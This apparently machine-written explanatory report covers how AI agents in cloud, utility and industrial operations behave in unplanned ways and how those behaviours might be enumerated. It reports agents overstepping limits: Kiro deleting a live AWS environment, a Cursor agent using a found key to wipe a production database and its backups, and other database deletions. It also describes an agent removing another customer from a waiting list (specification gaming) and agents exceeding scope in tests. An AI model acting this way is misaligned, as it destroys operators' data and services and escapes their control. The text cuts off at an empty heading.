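# Unanticipated behaviours of general-purpose AI in critical computing infrastructure, and how they can be enumerated

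## Where general-purpose AI sits in critical computing infrastructure

General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, now do part of the daily work of running cloud platforms, networks and utilities. They read alarms, propose repairs, write patches and, in some places, change live systems without human approval. They can do far more than the older automation, which did a fixed set of things, and the people who install them have usually examined only a small part of what they can do. Enumerating their unanticipated behaviours means trying to list them beforehand, estimate how often they will cause trouble, or at least estimate how many the list is missing.

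### Basic terms

The legal test for critical infrastructure in the United States dates from 2001 and is in the *Critical infrastructures protection* section of the U.S. Code. Systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", pass the test if their incapacity or destruction would have "a debilitating impact" on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. The test depends only on consequences, so a cloud data centre can pass it as well as a dam. Congress named telecommunications, energy, finance, water and transport in its findings, but the boundary has stayed vague. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still lists defining and identifying critical infrastructure among four areas of enduring concern. It is also less clear whether a system counts as incapacitated if it keeps running but does the wrong thing, which is one way general-purpose models can fail.

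Critical computing infrastructure consists of the computer systems whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services. It includes cloud platforms, networks, payment systems and the industrial control systems that run physical plant, which engineers call operational technology (OT). AI models are not themselves classed as critical infrastructure. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper from August 2026, urges the US president to designate AI as a critical sector in its own right, partly because so many other sectors now depend on models from a handful of providers.

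*The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, contrasts general-purpose AI, which can perform many distinct tasks across many applications, with narrow systems built for a single purpose such as fault detection or fraud monitoring. General-purpose AI is new to these sectors, but narrow AI is well established. Banks, for example, have used narrow AI to catch fraud for more than a decade.

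A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to software tools and let it plan and act in a loop, requesting an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. Each requested action, such as reading a log file or deleting a server, is a tool call. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* defines agents more narrowly, as acting "without human intervention". Many working agents stop and wait for a person, so that phrase describes only the most autonomous ones.

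### What the models do, and who approves it

The authority given to a model mostly falls into three levels: it may advise and leave every action to a person, act after approval, or act alone. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, similarly recommends that customers sort an agent's actions into "autonomous", "notify" and "approve" tiers, based on each action's impact and how easily someone can reverse it.

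The level of autonomy is often a setting. In Kiro, an AI coding agent from AWS, users can switch at any time between a supervised mode, where changes wait for the user's acceptance, and an autopilot mode, where the agent proceeds without it. Finer rules apply to individual commands. Even if a user has marked the archive program tar as trusted, Kiro asks for approval when a command includes either of two tar options that can launch another program. Someone had to identify and list those options in advance. Kiro also blocks any command it cannot parse well enough to check, and asks the agent to rewrite it.

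**Fault triage.** When an alarm fires, someone has to find out whether the fault is real, what broke and whom it affects. The models mostly advise on this work. AWS sells an agent that investigates incidents, looks for the root cause and drafts a plan to fix it. The company reports that preview customers saw root-cause accuracy of up to 94%. Even if that figure is right, about one diagnosis in seventeen would be wrong. LaunchDarkly, a software company, split the work among three agents, each with a narrow job, which communicate through its ticketing system. The engineer who described the project said the hard part was keeping them from "confidently doing the wrong thing".

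Code and patches written by AI usually take effect only after a person approves them. In a design that AWS describes, one agent writes the repair plan and another turns it into code and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews before it goes live. The protection this gives depends on how closely the reviewer reads, and there is a lot of code to review. ARI cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day, a share that has almost certainly grown since.

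**Configuration changes.** A configuration is the set of values that controls a running system, such as how much capacity it gets, who may access it and where traffic goes. The operator's permissions determine whether the AI needs a person's approval for all changes, some or none. Under the AWS tiers, a small, reversible adjustment could go ahead unattended, while deleting a database would require approval. Excessive permissions are riskiest here because a wrong value can take effect within seconds and without the tests that new code normally undergoes. The AWS outage of December 2025 involved an agent with permission to make changes.

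**Security operations.** Software has scanned security logs for anomalies since the 1990s, and general-purpose models now also analyse attackers' behaviour and repair weak code. Their authority to act without approval varies. In July, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), advised organisations using agents for cyber defence to log the agents' actions, watch for anomalous behaviour and keep a means of halting them. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the advice also includes human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, with more autonomy only as confidence grows. This leaves agents to do routine work alone, and because attackers move fast, organisations face steady pressure to treat more actions as routine.

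Official guidance on AI is strictest for operators of physical plant. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies set it out in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They use the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial networks into layers, from sensors and valves at level 0, through controllers and control rooms, to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Narrow predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, often on data that has left the plant network. Some AI systems at level 3 recommend actions to human operators. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such plants, and they want operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. They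 also warn that some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so a plant can acquire a model unintentionally.

Governments are both promoting and scrutinising AI in critical infrastructure. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US Energy Department funding for AI tools that help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. In *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (Federal News Network, 2026), department officials say AI is already helping them find weaknesses in the grid. New York's regulators opened an audit on 17 September 2026 into how gas, water and electric utilities use AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that they think this use creates new risks for critical infrastructure. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions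 fairly modest uses, such as inspecting facilities, modelling outages and serving customers, and some of these probably involve narrow AI. The regulators need an audit to learn where utilities use AI models, so they do not have a full list of the models, let alone of what the models might do.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly by agencies from five countries, says that AI agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". It also recommends agents for repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. These two statements are in tension, because a task that looks low-risk when it is assigned can prove riskier because of what it connects to. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) adds that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since AI needs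 the power, water and networks it helps to run.

### A triage agent at work

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one deployment in unusually concrete detail. Somarouthu is a developer on the Kiro team, which runs the serving path that carries users' requests to a fleet of AI models in several regions. The account is about Kiro's own product and appears on Kiro's blog, so the product's makers chose which examples to publish.

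An alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from one of those models were stalling partway through. The monitoring system opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program that continuously watches the ticket queue started one agent session for it. The session began with a file of operating rules, connections to tools (logs, tickets, deployment pipelines, code review, chat and read-only access to AWS accounts) and an index of 107 "skills", which are written playbooks that each cover one kind of situation. The agent opens the full text of a playbook only when a ticket matches it, because loading every playbook at once would fill the model's working context with irrelevant instructions.

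The agent then oriented itself, measured and classified the fault, and ruled out competing explanations. It published its findings on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, with each claim linked to the query behind it. It reported that streams were stalling silently because of either a production bug or capacity scaling, confirmed that customers were affected and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer read the brief, weighed the two possible causes and typed one sentence, something like "file the escalation" or "address the production bug".

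Reads made up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. A read changes nothing, and Somarouthu argues that the team can put gates on the remaining calls. This is a sensible design, but the percentage doesn't measure the calls' consequences. The other 3.1% include calls that affect other people's work. For example, the team had to build a shared tracker so that ten agents looking at the same incident would file one ticket with an upstream team instead of ten. Reads can also do harm indirectly, if a tired engineer receives a persuasive but wrong brief based on them.

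The systems around the agent can also fail. The team stores each human correction and feeds it into every later session. Somarouthu reports that the pipeline that captures these corrections once accepted whatever text was pending. A bad entry in such a store can affect every later investigation.

### Specified functions and goals in words

An engineer who writes a conventional program specifies what it does. Much industrial equipment runs on ladder logic, a notation in which each line switches an output when certain conditions hold, such as closing a valve when a tank is nearly full. Such programs have bugs, some of them serious, but a person can read every line, and testers can check the behaviour against the specification.

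The triage agent has no such list. Its engineers gave it a goal in words, some background and a set of tools, and during the investigation the result of each query determined the next one. The goal describes a good outcome but not how to reach it. The same ticket will not always lead to the same sequence of tool calls because, as CISA notes, engineers usually build randomness into language models so that identical inputs do not always get identical responses. A system's behaviour space is the set of all the sequences of actions and outputs it could produce in the conditions it may meet. An engineer could write the valve rule's whole behaviour space on a page, but nobody could do this for the agent.

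### What counts as unanticipated

An unanticipated behaviour is one that the people responsible for a system had not listed, tested for or planned for before it occurred. A behaviour can therefore be unanticipated at one company even if another already has it on a checklist.

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. The directorate's guidance had already described this pattern, called specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the literal objective in a way its user did not want, so someone could have foreseen the behaviour and written it down for this deployment. Other behaviours may be impossible to foresee, for instance because they arise only when several systems interact under conditions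 that have never occurred together. The joint guidance, as quoted by ASIS International, warns that combined risks become "increasingly difficult to predict, observe, and contain" as agents gain authority.

The distinction matters because more careful listing can catch only the foreseeable cases. It is also hard to apply honestly, because causes look obvious after an accident and almost any of them seems like something a competent analyst should have spotted. A fairer test is whether such an analyst would have found the cause in a realistic amount of time, using only the information available before the accident.

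### Three meanings of "enumerate"

The Australian Signals Directorate says organisations must anticipate what could go wrong with their agents. This could mean any of three things.

One way to enumerate unanticipated behaviours is to list failure modes, each of which groups many individual failures that share a pattern, such as "the agent harms a third party to finish its user's task". Analysts can derive failure modes from a system's design (hazard analysis) or find them by deliberately trying to make the system fail (red-teaming). CISA and its partners published such a list for industrial plants, with ten broad entries, from model drift to overreliance by operators. The agencies label the list non-exhaustive, and it contains no frequencies.

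It is also useful to estimate how often a named kind of unanticipated behaviour will occur in real use. This depends on scale and on the deployment distribution, meaning the mix of tasks and conditions the system meets. If an agent deletes the wrong resource once in every 100,000 tasks on average, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of including no wrong deletions, but a service that runs a million tasks a month will average ten a month. The risk from behaviours too rare to appear in small tests is called tail risk.

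The remaining sense of "enumerate" is to bound the behaviours nobody has named yet. An operator might have recorded 500 failures and sorted them into 20 kinds. Statisticians call the probability that the next failure fits none of those kinds the unseen mass. The operator can sometimes estimate it without knowing what a new kind would look like, but the estimate doesn't show how many kinds are missing or how much damage they would do.

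Success at one of these tasks is little evidence of success at the others. A long list can still miss much of what happens in practice, and low rates for every named failure don't limit how often unnamed ones occur. Coldicutt and colleagues, who analysed 333 sources, conclude that general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure is likely to widen the range of risks beyond what current assurance methods can handle, which could be true of any of the three tasks. In the 2001 act, Congress set the standard that disruptions to critical infrastructure should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable". "Rare" applies to all disruptions together, whether or not anyone had named them beforehand, so no list of named failures can show that a system meets this standard.

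## How a general-purpose model adds behaviours to an existing system

When an operator installs an agent, most of the system stays the same, including the logs, deployment pipelines and deletion commands that engineers already used. The agent adds a new way of choosing among them, and its choices can depend on wording, chance and text that nobody thought relevant.

### Tools in any order

A maintenance script calls its tools in the order its author wrote down, whereas an agent can call any of its tools at any step. With 30 tools and 15 steps, there are 30^15 (about 1.4 × 10^22) possible sequences of tool calls. Testing a million sequences per second would take about 450 million years. This count leaves out the arguments, the details the agent fills in for each call, such as which server to restart. If every tool had just ten plausible choices of arguments, the total would be 10^15 times larger.

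Most of these sequences do no harm, and many are equivalent, since the order in which an agent reads two logs usually makes no difference to the result. Nearly all the calls made by the triage agent that Somarouthu described were reads. Agents also tend to repeat the same sequences. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times. On average, a model used only 1.6 to 3.3 different tool orders in ten runs. The arguments varied more, but this variation did not predict failure, because much of it was as trivial as "Alice" versus "alice". Variation in tool order did predict failure, with agents getting 90.2% of runs right where their tool orders were most consistent and 61.2% elsewhere.

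These were mostly short tasks with ten simulated tools, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Ten runs are also too few to reveal rare behaviour.

It is therefore more useful to enumerate kinds of failure than individual sequences of tool calls. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts real incidents into kinds such as "unrequested actions", where an agent turns a request for information into an action with consequences. An enormous number of tool sequences fit that description, but a tester who knows the kind can look for it without trying them all. This only works for kinds that somebody has already identified. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled a long catalogue of risk sources for use as a checklist, but warn readers not to treat it as exhaustive.

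### Everything in the context

A line of ordinary code reads only the variables it names, but a language model's next output can depend on anything in its context. The context is all the text the model receives at that step, including the operator's rules, the user's request, earlier tool results and any stored memories. Developers can label some of this text as more important, but they cannot reliably stop the rest from affecting the output.

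Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether irrelevant personal memories change the settings an agent chooses for work tasks. In one scenario, the agent has a stored note that its user skims novels, and it must decide how thoroughly to validate a large product catalogue before merging it into production. Memories like this pushed models towards the quick check. The researchers tested eight models across 105 scenarios. Depending on the model, 38% to 83% of critical settings got worse when the memories carried this kind of bias, compared with 5% to 12% when they were neutral.

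These are worst-case rates, because the researchers refined the scenarios to cause as much drift as possible. Some of the effect came from words shared by the memories and the tools. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained in one model and 41% in another.

Dabas and colleagues then ran an automated scanner on 6,062 publicly listed tools, and it flagged 608 as vulnerable. In follow-up tests they induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and in 3 of 50 unflagged ones. If those samples are representative, about 14% of all the tools would drift under this kind of stress test, and the scanner missed nearly two in five of those. Ordinary test planning would miss this behaviour, because few testers would think to check whether a user's taste in books affects a database merge.

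Relevant text can also drop out of the context. Agent software often summarises a long context to save space, and *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that these summaries can silently omit rules the operator had set.

### Chance

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one by sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

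General-purpose models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

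The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. An agent's behaviour can therefore depend on how busy its provider's servers are. The researchers rewrote the calculations so that all 1,000 answers matched, but in a separate speed test their best version took 42 seconds to do work that had previously taken 26 seconds.

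Small differences between an agent's runs can grow because each output becomes part of the context for the next step. An agent with a 1% chance of leaving its usual route at each of 15 steps would leave it in about 14% of runs. Real variation is less evenly spread. In *ContractBench* (2026), which used temperature 0 and fixed model versions, eight of 33 tasks accounted for most of the variation between runs. On these tasks, agents changed strategy when data was about to expire or rate limits were tight. Such conditions are common during an outage, when operators most need predictable behaviour.

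Removing the randomness makes a failure reproducible, which helps engineers find its cause, but it doesn't reduce the number of contexts the agent may encounter.

### Goals with unstated limits

People leave a great deal out of instructions. An engineer who asks a colleague to remove the old test server does not add that the production server must stay up. An agent given the same instruction has to infer that limit.

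In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents do this. They built 69 operations tasks, such as rolling back a release or silencing an alert, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each, leaving everything else the same. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread. The table compares results at the two ends of each scale, counting only runs in which the agent acted.

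| What the instruction varied | Did the right thing and nothing more | Acted on a wrong target | Exceeded the necessary scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target: exact name to vague reference | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intended action: explicit to vague | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Possible damage: contained to widespread | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

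The bottom row is the most worrying for critical infrastructure. A careful engineer slows down when a mistake could spread through production, but the agents acted about as often in that situation (64.0% of runs) as when the damage would stay contained (65.5%), and they were no more accurate. They worked in simulated environments with nobody approving their commands, and two of the three models were small, so the rates do not predict accidents in a supervised deployment with a current model.

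Telling an agent its limits makes it much less likely to exceed them. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, compared pairs of prompts that were identical except for a passage setting out what the agent could touch. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, exceeded its authority in 17.1% of runs without the passage and in none with it. A passage that lists forbidden actions covers only those its writer thought of, while one that lists the only permitted actions covers more but also blocks useful steps that nobody listed. Even with clear instructions, some variation remains, as agents may still choose different plans when they repeat a well-specified task (*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, 2026).

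### Other agents

Some operators divide work among several agents, which then depend on each other's messages. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and communication can fail within any pair, sometimes for mundane reasons. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a user whose agent handed over a job and got nothing back. The software had added the user's message to the chat history too late for the receiving agent to see it.

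The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a study by Cemri and colleagues, who found 14 failure modes in seven multi-agent frameworks across more than 200 tasks. In one breakdown, poor specification or system design accounted for about 42% of the failures, and misalignment between agents, such as lost information or conflicting assumptions, for about 37%. The larger share came from how people had set the systems up, which is somewhat encouraging because designers can correct that.

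*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that the order in which models deliberate can also change the result dramatically, and that an early judgement can spread through the group whether or not it is correct. In fault triage, several agents could agree on a diagnosis mainly because one of them posted it early.

The problem is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an error can then pass from one company's agent to another's, with neither company able to see its whole path. Each agent may do its own task as specified while the combined result gets worse.

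### Safe parts that conflict

Parts that are safe alone can conflict when combined, a problem engineers call feature interaction. In the classic example, from telephone networks, call waiting alerts a busy subscriber to a second caller, while call forwarding sends that caller to another number. Designers must decide which feature takes precedence on a line that has both. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) extends this research to an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, memory and instructions.

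*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with only three tools, which list calendar events, change them and send email. A user books a private medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent reschedules the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, and the email reveals the appointment. There is no attacker, each tool works correctly, and the calls are in an acceptable order. The failure is in the text of the email, so testing every possible order of tool calls would miss it. The paper proposes finding such hazards with STPA, a hazard analysis method that examines interactions as well as individual parts.

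Suppose that leaking customer records requires both reading a database and posting to a public website. An agent that can only read the database cannot leak the records, and neither can one that can only post, but the two together can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that such cases exist whenever an outcome requires several capabilities at once. The proof uses a minimal example, which is enough to rule out any general guarantee that safe components make a safe system. How often safe components combine unsafely in real deployments has to be measured empirically.

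Testers can use combinatorial interaction testing, which checks small combinations of tools instead of whole sequences. Thirty tools make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so testing these would catch most conflicts if most involve only two or three tools. The method gives weaker assurance for agents than for ordinary software, because the same pair of tools can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

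### What the host system adds

Critical systems often contain old code whose authors have left, and they keep running partly because the staff know what not to do. For example, everyone on a team may know never to restart two particular services together, although nobody has written it down. An agent that knows only the documentation can break such a rule without knowing it exists.

In a small test, Qu and colleagues asked four coding agents to tidy a directory of five files. One file, .env.old, looked like rubbish but held the only copy of the passwords and keys for a production system. Three of the four agents deleted it. A new employee might have done the same, but would probably ask someone first and would not be tidying hundreds of directories at once.

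The platform can also disrupt an agent that is working correctly. Cloud platforms routinely restart or replace containers, the disposable packages in which they run software. An agent that keeps its notes inside a container can lose them partway through a repair. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) compares what agent frameworks require with what deployment platforms do during restarts, replacements and shutdowns.

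The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts are tightly coupled and interact in ways operators cannot foresee. Tight coupling means that one event quickly triggers the next, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), Sharma and Pursiainen apply the idea to AI in critical infrastructure. They argue that a small initial failure can cascade far from its origin because other sectors depend on electricity and computing.

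Ji and colleagues' results fit this account. In tasks that changed a single bounded object, such as a code branch or a stored file, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the task type. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. In both of these categories, many services share one mechanism, so a change meant for one can affect them all. The 77.2% figure rests on few tasks, so the researchers treat it as a trend rather than a precise estimate.

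Perrow's critics point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. Those organisations rely on experienced people who constantly check one another's work. Replacing those people with agents weakens that defence, but having agents do some of the checking may strengthen it.

### Many operators, one model

Engineers often protect a service by duplicating it, so that a backup takes over if the original fails. This doesn't work if one cause disables both copies, which is called common-mode failure. Suppose ten utilities each have a one in 1,000 chance that an agent disables something important on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten happen that day is 10^-30. If all ten utilities rely on the same model and the model itself causes the failures, for example because an update changes how it interprets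 a common alarm, the chance could be close to one in 1,000.

Buying models from different suppliers makes their failures only partly independent, so an operator can't calculate the chance of a joint failure by multiplying their failure rates together. The irrelevant memories in Dabas and colleagues' tests affected all eight models, which came from several companies. Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the models are likely to share weaknesses. But the size of the effect varied more than twofold across the eight models, and the four agents in Qu and colleagues' tidying test each spared a different set of files.

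The software around a model also affects its behaviour. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product it ran in. The lowest rates came from a product that asks before continuing. Two operators using the same model can therefore face quite different risks, and neither can determine its own risk from a safety test of the model alone.

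### Ashby's law and a predicted incident

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby gave the classic argument for using such complicated systems for control. His law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it must handle.

Ashby derived the law of requisite variety from a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell holds the resulting outcome. The derivation assumes that no outcome appears twice in a column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, a controller must therefore use a different response for each disturbance. With three responses, it can produce the same outcome for at most three disturbances, so nine disturbances lead to at least three outcomes. In general,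 r disturbances and c responses lead to at least r/c outcomes. Measured in logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. By this reasoning, a repair script with 20 responses that faced 500 kinds of fault, each requiring its own treatment, would leave at least 25 different outcomes where the operator wants only one, a healthy service.

Real systems often don't meet the condition about columns, because one response can deal with many disturbances. Restarting a server clears a wide range of faults, and spare capacity absorbs others without any response. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore subtracts a further term for this buffering, and gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment just by speeding up or slowing down its random movements. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status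 of Requisite Variety*, objects more broadly that the law is a limited tautology, and that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to miss other options. Ashby had already accepted part of this, writing that the law "owes nothing to experiment". The law gives the minimum variety that a controller needs under certain conditions, but a controller with enough variety may still choose badly.

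Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, applied the law to AI agents in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (August 2026). Hochstein argues that operations work consists of control actions that keep a system healthy. Agents are complex enough, in principle, to handle a very wide range of faults, but that complexity also makes their behaviour hard for people to reason about. This matters most when the system enters a state that the agents cannot handle.

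Hochstein was responding to Boris Tane, an entrepreneur who wants agents to respond first to alarms and call a person only for something "genuinely novel". Hochstein expects that some teams will try this and that it will work in many cases. But when agents face an incident they cannot fix, Hochstein predicts that they will try anyway and make the fault worse, and that people will join only after several failed repairs. Those people would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed since. They might even have to fight agents still attempting repairs.

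This scenario is a prediction, and Hochstein does not estimate how likely it is. There is some evidence that the conditions for it exist. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that models are excellent at reading logs but still prone to confusing correlation with causation when they look for the cause of an incident. An agent that mistakes a symptom for the cause would repair the wrong thing, and might then try another repair when the system did not improve.

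Tane's plan depends on agents stopping to call someone when a task is beyond their ability. Ji and colleagues' tests provide indirect evidence on this, since many of their instructions left out information the agent needed. The agents asked a question instead of acting in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and the product. An operator who adopted Tane's plan with an agent at the low end of that range would have little reason to expect a call in time.

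## Incidents in which AI agents behaved in ways their operators had not planned for

Ji and colleagues tested agents in simulated systems, where wrong deletions did no real harm. Since late 2025, agents have made similar mistakes in live systems. For several of these incidents, we can reconstruct the agent's task, permissions and actions, and the resulting damage. The cause is harder to establish, and the companies that sell the agents have an interest in which explanation is accepted.

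### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions (separate groups of data centres) in mainland China. The company wrote an internal report on the cause but, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never made it public. The public information therefore comes from four unnamed people, whose account the Financial Times published in February 2026, and from Amazon's reply.

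The reports are least specific about the task. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* states only that engineers had deployed the Kiro agent to make "certain changes". Gizmodo adds that the agent was working autonomously when it ran into a problem.

Gizmodo reports that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes Amazon as saying that users configure which actions Kiro can take, and that by default it asks before taking any. Amazon said the engineer here had "broader permissions than expected", and the usual check apparently did not happen.

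The agent then chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which means removing the resources that a service runs on and building a new copy. Engineers routinely do this with test systems because it is quick and clears undiagnosed faults. In a live system, customers may have no service until the new copy works.

The newspaper's sources say the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon calls it brief but gives no duration. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. Both accounts could be accurate, since customers may well not complain about being unable to look up their cloud costs for half a day. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services. Engadget notes that Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software, so conventional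 automation caused far more disruption than Kiro did.

Amazon disputes the cause. It says the interruption resulted from user error, a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account), and could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It calls the involvement of AI a coincidence. It later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Several employees told the Financial Times that this was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is "entirely false".

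The two accounts of the December event can be reconciled. The deletion needed both a role that allowed it and a decision to carry it out, and had either been missing, Cost Explorer would have stayed up. Amazon's explanation is about the role, and the employees' explanation is about the decision. The risk of such a deletion is the probability that the permission exists, multiplied by the probability that whoever holds it uses it. Peer review of access lowers the first probability. Giving the work to an agent instead of a script or a person changes the second, but nobody has published by how much.

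Amazon is right that the role would have been dangerous whoever used it. But a script deletes an environment only if its author wrote that step, and an engineer might have hesitated before deleting a live service to fix a fault in it. If the employees' account is correct, Kiro came up with the deletion itself, so "coincidence" is too strong. Both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription, and some employees may have resented the target of 80% weekly use that leadership had set for them.

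A list drawn up beforehand could certainly have included the failure mode, in which an agent deletes a live resource in order to repair it. This is easy to imagine, and AWS already advises customers to have a person approve deletions. The operator had not planned for one engineer's permissions letting the agent go ahead without approval. That might appear in a list of ways an approval step can fail, but it would not appear in a list of things agents do.

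A similar dispute followed outages on Amazon's shopping website and app in March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that an internal document originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that one was a user error which its systems allowed to spread too far. An outsider would need the change records to judge between these accounts.

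### Deleted databases

Smaller operators have lost more. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a new website and let the agent make the changes itself. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the real system from material that was safe to delete. The agent was supposed to remove duplicates but erased the live network, the services and a database holding years of course data. Nolan reports that Grigorev eventually recovered the data with help from AWS support.

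Grigorev accepted the blame, saying he had "over‑relied" on the agent and removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. To save time, some programmers let Claude Code act without asking.

Operators don't need to foresee how a bad outcome will come about if they can name the outcome and block it. An analyst could easily have listed "deletes the wrong target" as a failure mode, though hardly anyone would have listed "the user has just bought a laptop" as a trigger. A rule that a person must approve every deletion would have covered that trigger and every other one, provided the person noticed what they were approving.

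In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model, was doing a routine task for the startup PocketOS. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent found an access key in the code it was scanning, used it to reach the production database and deleted both the database and its backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, also reports that the deletion took nine seconds. These are not the strongest sources, since Smith was writing on a community blog and Mallett wrongly describes Cursor as an Anthropic product, but they agree on the main event.

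On this account, the agent could get access to the production database without anyone granting it. An agent's real permissions include every key and password it can find, so an operator who reviews only the agent's settings will underestimate them. This kind of failure was foreseeable, since human intruders have long searched code for keys. One key apparently gave access to both the data and the backups. If so, the backups gave no protection against anyone who held that key. Nine seconds is too short for a person watching to understand the deletion and stop it, so any human check has to come before it starts.

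Later cases are similar. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. The developer had given it unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported that an agent with access to a production server had wiped a finished season and months of work with it.

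Antipov's headline comes from the agent's own report, which translates as "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The PocketOS agent apologised too. These confessions are weak evidence about causes, because an agent's explanation, like its other output, depends on its context. By then the context shows that the database is missing, and it may also include messages from an angry user. Logs of the agent's tool calls are much better evidence.

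None of these systems was critical infrastructure. A bank or a grid operator would normally have independent backups and stricter approval rules, so the losses mostly show what can happen without those safeguards. The Kiro case suggests that even at a company with such safeguards, one engineer can be working without them.

### The Medicare portal breach

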